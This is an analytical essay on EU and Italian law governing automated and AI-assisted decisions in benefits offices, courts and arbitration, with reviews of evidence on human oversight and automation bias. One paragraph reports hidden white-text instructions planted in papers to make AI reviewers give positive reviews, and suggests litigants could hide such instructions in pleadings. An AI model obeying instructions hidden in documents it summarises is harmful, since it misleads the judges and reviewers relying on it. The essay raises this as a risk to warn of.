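Credit agencies can usually explain a score if a court makes them. The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, concerns systems whose results might be impossible to explain. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out unknown terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

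The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It ruled out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", partly because the directive requires pre-determined criteria. The Court also cited "the opacity which characterises the way in which artificial intelligence technology works", as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. It reasoned that a passenger may lose her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 if nobody can tell why a program matched her.

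Verfassungsblog (2023) considers the exact scope of this ban debatable. Even if the ban doesn't cover a model that stopped learning before installation, the model may be as hard to understand as one that is still learning, and the Court's point about remedies would apply to it equally. A unit using such a model would be safer if its staff could say why each match occurred.

The directive requires a person to review every match individually before the unit passes it on. The Court used error figures to explain why this matters. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people the automated checks had identified were false matches. At that rate, a unit that forwarded 600 matches without review would give the police the names of at least 500 people whom a reviewer would have cleared.

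The Court requires each unit to give reviewers objective criteria for judging a match and to keep records that allow others to check the work. If the reviewer and the program disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. These safeguards depend on the reviewer knowing why the program flagged someone. An officer who sees only the word "match" can confirm that the passport belongs to the right person, but can't judge whether that person's journey is suspicious.

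Authorities don't have to show passengers the criteria during the administrative procedure, because a smuggler could use them to plan a route. But passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the court and normally the passenger must be able to examine the actual criteria, except where state security is at risk.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

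The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that are solely automated. If the error score flags Ana's file and an inspector reads it before cutting her benefit, she probably can't use that right, even if the score influenced him.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She then has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision.

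The article doesn't cover ordinary software, so it wouldn't help Ana with the income test. It also excludes AI used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, and lets EU or national law make further exceptions. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Even where it applies, the office could satisfy it without telling Ana why the model had selected her and not her neighbour. To describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, the office might tell her that a model selected her file, that an inspector compared her payslips with the register, and that he found an undeclared payment.

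The deployer must provide the explanation, even if it bought the model and needs the supplier's help to understand it. The right to an explanation will probably have no practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

### Officials who find their reasons afterwards

Requiring machines to explain their decisions may hold them to a standard that people don't meet. Officials often decide first and look for reasons later, and they may not know what moved them. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. Asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. An officer who distrusts people with irregular pay could likewise refuse a hardship payment and then give a plausible justification based on rent levels.

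This is a fair account of how people think, but legal reasons don't have to record somebody's thoughts accurately. They are grounds that the authority must be prepared to defend. If the officer writes that back pay counts in the month when the employer pays it, a judge can test that against the statute. The next tenant with back pay can insist on the same treatment, even if it would now suit the office to count the money differently. If the officer's written ground is bad in law, her private dislike of irregular pay doesn't help her. But the sceptic is partly right, because that dislike can still do damage if she finds a good ground.

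EU institutions must normally give their reasons with the decision, and cannot repair a complete lack of reasons by supplying them in court. German law more leniently lets an authority add missing reasons until proceedings end in the last court that hears evidence. A later deadline makes it easier for an authority to fit its reasons to the claimant's arguments.

A program can meet the same standard, and the income test does so better than most officers would because it applies the stated rule to everyone. With a learned score, the explanation "Irregular pay raised your score" commits the office to very little, because the model might give another tenant with the same pay pattern a lower score because of her age or address, and the next retraining could change both results. The explanation also doesn't justify the score. An officer who refused Ana because of irregular pay would have to show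 why that was relevant under the statute, and an office that relies on the score should have to show the same.

Language models make it easier to hide the difference between the stated reasons and what determined the result. An office could use one to generate a fluent paragraph of reasons under every score, mentioning Ana's payslips and the right section of the statute, although neither had affected the result. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" rules this out. But Ana couldn't detect it from the letter, and a judge could detect it only by comparing the letter with what the system had done.

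## Why judging is reserved to human judges

If Ana takes the benefits office to court, a judge will have to decide whether her back pay belongs to March. Some European countries would let a program refuse her claim, but lawmakers want a person to decide her lawsuit.

### The rule in EU and Italian law

Under the AI Act's *Recital 61*, AI may support judges but not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding on its own. The binding text in Annex III, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, is milder. It lists as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to specific facts, and high-risk systems are legal if they meet the Act's requirements. So if a member state let a well-supervised model decide parking appeals, the main legal obstacle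 would be the right to a fair hearing, and the only further obstacle from the AI Act would be the recital.

The European Commission has published examples of which systems are high-risk. A system that reads the file, finds the applicable law and drafts a judgment is high-risk, even if it handles only small claims or undisputed debts. So is a system that picks precedents by analysing the facts of the case. Keyword search engines fall outside the category, as do programs that anonymise judgments or transcribe hearings. A program that sorts new claims into contract and inheritance cases is exempt unless it also recommends which claims are admissible. The Commission would also exempt a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft seems to miss, as long as it doesn't suggest answers.

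Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) requires the magistrate to make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. Because the article lists these steps separately, a judge who let a model decide whether a witness was credible would break the law even if she then chose the outcome herself.

Under the rest of Article 15, the justice ministry regulates AI for organising court services and simplifying judicial work, promotes training, and authorises any use of AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act fully applies. The authorisation power doesn't cover administrative and tax courts. This arrangement is slightly awkward because judges are meant to be independent of the government. The ministry can't tell a judge how to decide, but it can influence which tool she uses to search for precedents.

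The idea predates both laws. In December 2018 the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Gallone (2024), in *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*, treats it as the first step in making an implicit principle explicit. The charter's principles cover fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. Under user control, judges must be free to depart from a tool's result, and people must be told if AI has processed their case and be able to object, so that a court hears them directly. Article 15, by contrast, applies whatever the parties want.

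Later guidance deals largely with chatbots, which few people had in mind in 2018. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (2026) lists 2025 guidelines from UNESCO and CEPEJ, and recommendations from Italy's judicial council, which updated them on 22 July 2026. In the original version, *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), the council noted that anyone, including judges, could already use public AI tools while the ministry was still preparing its own.

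### Judges who answer only to the law

Article 101 of the Italian Constitution makes judges subject only to the law. A court therefore needs a statute to bring in software, because an internal act isn't a law. An administrative office can bring it in by an internal act, at least according to those who see software as a tool. In *La decisione giudiziaria robotica* (2018), the constitutional lawyer Massimo Luciani further concluded that a judge who had to follow a prediction drawn from past judgments would be subject to case law and no longer only to the law.

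Gallone also cites the rules that judges must be appointed by competition, protected from removal and impartial, all of which assume a human judge. He reports an ingenious reading of Article 25, which says that nobody may be taken from their "natural judge". On this reading, "natural" means the opposite of "artificial", so everyone has a right to a human judge. This is unlikely to be the original meaning, because the phrase is there to stop governments from picking a court after the event. The appointment rules don't prove much either, because all judges were human in 1947, when the rules were written.

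The argument from independence is better because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. Somebody has to choose, train and update a model, and whoever does so can change the outcome of thousands of cases without appearing in any of them. Ana's opponent is a public office, and a government that wanted to spend less on rent support could retrain a model more easily than it could dismiss several hundred judges. Luciani's own reason was more personal. If he had to distrust somebody, he would rather it were the judge than the programmer, because lawyers can check and criticise a judge's assumptions far more easily.

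### The right to a hearing

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal, and Article 47 of the EU Charter contains a similar guarantee. According to Gallone, the European Court of Human Rights understands impartiality as the absence of prejudice in a person, and its rules on public hearings presuppose direct contact between judge and parties. Training may bias a model against some kinds of claimant even though the model has no financial interest in the case, and the parties cannot discover that bias by checking for conflicts of interest.

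A hearing also has to be able to change the result. Torchia asks how lawyers' arguments could influence an outcome that a program has computed from earlier cases. This was a strong objection to older prediction tools, which used features such as the type of claim and the court, but it is weaker against a language model that reads the pleadings and answers each point. Personal contact with a judge matters most when the judge has to decide whether to believe someone. It can't be essential to every fair trial, because courts decide many small cases on paper. The EU's procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, for example, is normally written.

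### Departing from past decisions

Suppose 38 of 40 courts have counted back pay in the month when the employer paid it. A model that predicts the most likely judgment will draft one against Ana. A judge who reads the 38 judgments might notice that those claimants had all agreed to late payment, whereas Ana's employer failed to pay her on time. If she wins and other courts follow, the law has changed. The model can learn the new rule afterwards, but if judges had been signing its drafts, there would have been no new rule to learn.

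Taglianetti and Amitrano (2026), in *Intelligenza Artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale*, warn of this flattening and consider whether self-training systems could change direction on their own. They argue that some judicial tasks have no ready-made ranking of interests. When Italian administrative courts reviewed school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, they had to weigh children's education and parents' work against public health, and no statute ranked these interests.

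A language model can argue for a new legal distinction if asked, so the objection to machine judges can't rest on their being unable to think of one. The harder question is who should have the authority to turn it into law. A judge does so in one case, other judges may refuse to follow, and an appeal court or parliament can step in. If every courtroom used the same model, it would change the law everywhere at once, and, as Torchia points out, an appeal would only repeat the first judgment.

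Natalino Irti, who gave the opening address at the 2018 conference on robotic decisions, worried instead that law was becoming less calculable. His *Un diritto incalcolabile* ("An incalculable law", 2016) takes up Max Weber's idea that a market economy needs law whose results businesses can calculate in advance. Weber compared the judge in such a system to a vending machine that takes in the facts and the fee and gives out a judgment with reasons. For Irti, law is calculable when a statute describes a type of situation and attaches a consequence to it, so that the judge only has to check whether the facts fit. It stops being calculable when judges decide by values and broad principles, as he thought they increasingly did.

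On this view, a machine could judge only where the law still consists of rules like the €1,400 limit, and it could not decide what counts as "exceptional hardship". But this is a better argument for clear statutes than for machine judges, because a human judge who applies the €1,400 limit is already about as predictable as a program.

### The case for machine judges

The best argument for automation concerns people who never get to court. If Ana has €200 at stake, a lawyer costs €600 and a hearing is 14 months away, her right to a human judge is worth very little. A program could answer within a day. It would treat her the same as the tenant next door, whose case might otherwise go to a judge with a different view of back pay. The court could also test the program on 1,000 old cases before using it, which no one can do with a judge.

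German courts already use computers, without AI, to process orders for payment. The court doesn't examine whether the debt is real, but a debtor who objects within two weeks can have a judge hear the case. Estonia never built the robot judge for small claims that newspapers described in 2019, and its justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing one.

The German procedure suggests the most defensible version of a machine court, in which the program decides first and either party can get a judge free of charge by asking. This would fit the 2018 charter rather well, but it would probably breach Article 15 if the program were AI, because a model would have decided the cases in which nobody asked for a judge. As with automated refusals, people who don't know they can ask for a person lose by default, and they are often the people cheap justice was supposed to help.

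Courts can also use AI to work faster while leaving decisions to judges. Sky TG24's *La Corte di Cassazione utilizza l'AI per smaltire i ricorsi tributari* (2026) describes a pilot project in which the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, used AI to sort its backlog of long and complex tax appeals. The results were good, and the court wants to use AI for more disputes.

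### Models and judges on the same cases

In an experiment published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal adapted from a real one. They varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics made him sympathetic. Those characteristics had a large effect on the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics.

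In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared the model with 31 of the judges. Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, much as law students had done. No prompt Posner and Saran tried made it behave like the judges.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a case that 61 federal judges had already decided in another experiment. The question was which of two states' laws governed a claim after a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

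These results count against the view that human judges apply rules more reliably. They are weaker evidence that the judges were wrong to depart from the rules, because "correct" meant the answer that legal doctrine gave, and some judges may have preferred an answer that seemed fairer. Each case also came as a tidy file with one legal question, no witnesses and no lawyer trying to mislead anyone. Ana's office could reasonably want the formalist to apply the €1,400 limit. Ana might want the sympathetic judge to decide her hardship claim, but an appeal court cannot review sympathy that never appears in the reasons.

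### A draft that needs only a signature

A busy judge could paste a case file into a chatbot, skim the draft judgment and sign it. Article 15 forbids this if the model has in effect decided the case, but the judgment and its reasons would look like those in any other case.

So far, judges' use of AI has been discovered through their carelessness. Zazoom's *Ho sistemato la parte finale la svista del giudice nella sentenza* (2026) reports an AI-related slip on the third page of a judgment by the tax court in Palermo. In a civil judgment from Oristano, in Sardinia, the judge had left in a chatbot's offer to prepare a paragraph. The appeal court refused to annul the judgment, according to L'Italiano's *«Perfetto, ti scrivo la sentenza». Il giudice usa ChatGPT* (2026), because the phrase didn't prove that the judge had delegated the decision. The court has a point, since he could have made up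 his mind first and then asked for help with the wording. But it is hard to see what evidence a losing party could find that would prove delegation if a chatbot's own words in the judgment don't.

Deciding a case is hard to separate from writing the reasons, because the writing tests the decision. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a result and found that they couldn't. A judge who decides first and leaves the drafting to a model loses this check, because the model will produce a justification for whatever result she gives it. Article 15 doesn't mention the writing of reasons, however, so a judge might argue that it allows her to do this.

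The Court of Cassation may settle some of this. According to Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi*, the court's interlocutory order 27957 of 2026 concerns generative AI in the drafting of judgments and could lead to a ruling by the Joint Sections, its most authoritative panel. One possible test would treat a judgment as the judge's own unless there are unmistakable signs that nobody checked it, such as citations of nonexistent precedents. This test would catch careless judges who use poor software, but could miss equally careless judges whose software makes no obvious errors.

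Judges who use AI improperly could also be disciplined. Sanlorenzo (2026), in *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale*, identifies existing offences that could apply, including improperly entrusting a magistrate's work to others and giving reasons that are only apparent. The same problem of proof arises here. The courts could log how long each judge spent on a draft, but if the ministry could read the log, that would itself threaten judicial independence.

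Even using AI only to summarise carries a risk. In 2025 Nikkei Asia found that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. A litigant could hide similar instructions in a pleading, and a judge who read only the summary would not know they were there.

The ban stops a ministry from openly installing a system that decides cases. It can't stop an individual judge from signing a draft unread, but most judges will presumably obey the rule even when nobody can catch them breaking it.

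### What courts have required of judges

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret.

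In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of the tool. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence other than the score. The report must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had found that such tools might rate minority offenders as higher risk too often. The court thought it enough that Loomis could check the data about himself. He never learned how the program weighted those data, and an EU court would now find that difficult to accept after *Dun & Bradstreet*.

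In a Colombian case, an autistic child's family wanted his health insurer to cover the full cost of his therapy. The appeal judge put four legal questions to ChatGPT and copied the answers into his judgment. In judgment T-323 of August 2024, the Constitutional Court considered whether this respected due process. According to *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia* (Longo, 2026), the Court answered that judges may use AI as long as it doesn't replace human judgement. They may use it to take notes, classify documents, find relevant case law, and correct or summarise texts under their own supervision. The Court set twelve criteria, including transparency, privacy, verification and human control.

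Both courts relied on what the judge had decided without the machine. The Wisconsin judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Colombian court found that the judge had turned to ChatGPT only after reaching his decision. Neither claim is easy to test, but the Colombian judge had disclosed that he used ChatGPT, which allowed others to review what he did. Transparency is therefore probably the most useful of the twelve criteria, provided that judges who comply aren't worse off for it, since punishing disclosure would teach other judges to hide their use of chatbots.

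### Arbitrators whom the parties choose

Arbitration is private judging by agreement. If two builders can choose a retired engineer to settle their dispute, it is less obvious why they shouldn't choose a program. Several of the arguments for human judges are much weaker here, because the builders can give up a public hearing and their award doesn't set a precedent for anyone else.

The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes that arbitrators decide on documents alone. It developed the system using more than 1,500 past construction awards. Both sides must agree to use the system, which analyses their claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it. In Baum and Laux's terms that person is a gate, so the service is closer to a court with a very capable clerk than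 to a robot judge. A start-up went further by offering awards made by its software, Arbitrus, which its founders promoted in a 2025 paper, *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*.

An arbitration award is useful only if a court will enforce it. French law requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons. The New York Convention of 1958, under which most countries enforce foreign awards, doesn't require arbitrators to be human, but it lets a court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. A party who wins before a program in one country may therefore have to persuade a judge in another that the program counts as an arbitrator.

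In the EU, AI systems that do this work will count as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Article 15 of the Italian law covers magistrates, not arbitrators. Article 13 might apply to an arbitrator who is a practising lawyer, since it allows professionals to use AI only for supporting tasks and requires their own intellectual work to predominate.

Consent is also a weaker justification for AI arbitration outside business. Two construction firms with lawyers can weigh the fee and speed against the risk of a strange award, but a tenant who accepts 30 pages of conditions to rent a flat online hasn't really chosen an AI arbitrator. EU consumer law may well treat the arbitration clause as unfair.

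## What human review achieves in practice

Laws that require a person to check a machine's decisions assume that the person will improve them, but a reviewer can also make them worse by overturning correct ones. An office can tell whether review improves decisions if it knows how often the system errs, what share of the errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of the correct decisions the reviewer overturns. Few offices collect all three figures.

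### When review adds errors

Suppose a hypothetical program decides 1,000 claims and gets 10% of them wrong. An officer reviews all 1,000. She corrects 30% of the 100 wrong decisions, which removes 30 errors, but she also reverses 5% of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45. Her review therefore increases the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 115.

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

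error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of sound results reversed.

In the example, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.045. If the officer still caught 30% of the errors, she would have to reverse fewer than 3.3% of the sound decisions for her review to do any good.

A better program makes this harder, because it leaves her fewer errors to find and more sound decisions to spoil. The same officer would have these results with four different programs:

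| Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Sound decisions she reverses | Errors after review | Reversal rate at which review stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 | 3.3% |
| 40 | 12 | 48 | 76 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 | 0.6% |

An officer who confirms everything scores zero on both sides. She does no damage, but the office might as well not employ her.

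The effect of review on the number of errors depends heavily on which files are reviewed. In the earlier example of 300 refusals, 12 of the 15 mistakes were among the 20 files where the form and the register disagreed. The program was wrong in 60% of those files, so an officer who reviewed them and caught only 30% of the errors would still reduce the total if she reversed fewer than 45% of the sound refusals among them.

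The condition also gives every error equal weight, but a benefits office may consider some errors worse than others. Suppose the program's 100 errors were all wrongful refusals, and the officer's 45 were all payments to people just over the limit. If the office thinks a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as an undeserved payment, removing 30 refusals prevents 90 units of harm, while adding 45 payments causes 45. The review would then be worthwhile even though the number of errors went up.

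### Experiments with older systems

The classic evidence of automation bias comes from cockpit research. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Students whose aid failed to flag those events caught only 59%, although their gauges were accurate. The AI Act explicitly mentions this bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that choice.

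Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

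The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment didn't defer more to the algorithm either, and they showed no such selectivity. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then fresh in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. People who defer equally to a program and an expert may also still be deferring too much to both.

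Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers and reported in *‘Just like I thought’* that the officers followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers may well stop a faulty system from misleading them, but a fair system can't do much to correct their prejudices.

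The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They trained models to predict who would do well. In summer 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these participants. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

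About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both advised groups which kind of system they had, and warned the group with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, that group followed its system's advice no less than the other group followed the fair system's.

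Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair system and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The bias against women therefore came from the software, and the professionals who were supposed to stop it did not. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a system as without one.

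The participants did not follow the advice blindly, though. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Their choices lost much of the systems' accuracy while still retaining some of the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's own summary, by EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination, and this experiment supports that.

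*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

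In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly the arrangement oversight laws call for. Whether human involvement improved accuracy depended heavily on who was better at the task. One study used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

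Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. If so, an officer who has applied the rent statute for ten years should be good at reviewing the income test. She has no comparable expertise in the error score, which depends on patterns in thousands of old claims she has never seen.

### Findings since language models arrived

Few of those systems were language models, which can read a case file and argue about it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built a self-updating review of experiments with generative AI. AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the figures, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers.

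The pattern is much the same. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The review includes only peer-reviewed publications, and peer review takes time, so many of the models it covers are presumably weaker than those an office can buy now. People tend to add least where the AI outperforms them, so newer models could make the shortfall larger.

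Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, studied a situation much closer to Ana's. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities that help people apply for SNAP, the American food benefit formerly called food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

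| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers with the best chatbots would have scored at least 96% if they had copied every answer. On the hardest questions, they scored 22% without help and only 65% with a perfect chatbot, because they rejected so many correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The same caseworkers also followed bad advice. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds, so they made mistakes on rules they would otherwise have known.

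The participants were not the officials who decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, though a caseworker normally would. More than a third failed an attention check. The researchers kept these people in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), 61 community health workers in India did something similar. On questions with a clear answer, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its wrong ones, so they rejected 15.3% and 41.3% respectively. If they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with a right one, and every right answer they rejected with a wrong one, the formula gives a threshold of about 27%. Their review would reduce errors if the chatbot was wrong more often than that, and add errors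 if it was wrong less often.

The most encouraging result concerns default judgments, which American courts can give a claimant when the defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In California debt cases, somebody must first check that the papers meet the statutory requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that recommends an answer for each requirement and links it to the supporting passage or table in the file. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The largest gains came on requirements that need a long search through the documents.

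The links probably matter a great deal. Earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues found that explanations of how a model reached its answer can make people rely on wrong answers more, while evidence they can check makes them rely on wrong answers less. If a program told Ana's officer that March pay was too high and opened the payslip at the line marked "arrears", she could see the problem in seconds. A paragraph on why irregular pay tends to go with errors would help her much less.

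A human-AI team can become more accurate as its AI improves and still fall further behind the AI alone. In Los Angeles, for example, the caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's, but more slowly. The 2024 meta-analysis compared human-AI combinations with the AI alone, so it does not support the inference in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

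### How often officials err without AI

A machine with human review may make worse decisions than one without it, but still do better than the officials it replaces. There is little evidence on how well those officials decide, because gathering it requires someone to redo a random sample of finished decisions.

SNAP is an exception. Every month, state auditors draw a random sample of households, re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and calculate the correct benefit. They count a payment as wrong if it differs from the correct benefit by more than a set amount, which was $56 in the 2024 financial year. Adding overpayments and underpayments together, the US Department of Agriculture put that year's national error rate at 10.93% of the value of all benefits. This shows that a conventional welfare system, with trained staff and federal auditors, can make errors equal to about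 a tenth of the benefits it pays. The rate isn't a pure measure of human error, because agencies already use computers to calculate benefits and some of the mistakes start with applicants who leave out a job.

Before testing their assistant, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. Of the audited cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the claimant should have corrected before judgment. The audit covered only granted requests, so it does not measure how many bad claims the attorneys stopped.

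Appeal figures are a poor substitute for such audits. British claimants win well over half of the disability benefit appeals that are heard, but most people who receive a decision never reach a hearing, and those who persist tend to have strong cases. A low success rate would be just as hard to interpret if people had given up.

To defend its income test, Ana's office could give 500 old claims to experienced officers, have a second team establish the right answers, and compare the officers' mistakes with the program's. It should also look at who suffers from each side's mistakes, since a program repeats its mistake for everyone in the same position.

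### Rules that make bad systems respectable

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, thinks that oversight rules can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to depart from a recommendation, and the strictest require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that these documents rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight they required, and that most of the research suggested people couldn't.

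His further argument is about what happens when a government adopts such a rule anyway. Suppose critics show that Ana's error score treats people with irregular pay unfairly. Without the rule, the office would have to defend the score itself, but now it can reply that an inspector always makes the decision. This reassures Parliament, and the office keeps the score. The supplier, meanwhile, requires users by contract to exercise their own judgement. When a tenant loses her flat, everybody blames the inspector, who had three minutes for the file.

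Green would allow government algorithms and human oversight of them, but he would first require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency would publish both and could start using the system only after public review and approval. Human oversight would not justify using a system that violates basic rights or isn't reliable enough.

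*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose models are harder to oversee than narrow tools. An officer can oversee a narrow tool because she contributes something the tool lacks, such as knowledge of the neighbourhood. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, so she can check it only by redoing the analysis, which saves the police no time. On this view, it is incoherent to promise both full productivity gains and full human judgement.

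Checking a summary of a 200-page file requires reading the file, since nobody can otherwise see what the summary left out. Other outputs are quicker to check. The Los Angeles students were both faster and more accurate with a language model, because checking a quotation takes less time than finding it. For agents that take many steps by themselves, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise the work as it happens, because reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch errors. That would be expensive and would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

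Others respond to Green by proposing ways to improve review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations, training about automation bias, and monitoring of how fast officials approve results and how often they override them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who are present but powerless. It recommends that organisations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need, and whether their employer protects them when they disagree.

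Override rates are easy to collect, but an officer who knows her manager is watching can fake them by reversing a few decisions a week at random. Airport security uses a better method, in which scanners occasionally show staff an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag and record whether they notice it. A benefits office could similarly add 50 decisions known to be wrong and 50 known to be sound to an officer's queue. If she corrected 20 of the wrong ones (40%) and reversed two of the sound ones (4%), her review would reduce errors overall for any program that is wrong in more than about 9% of cases.

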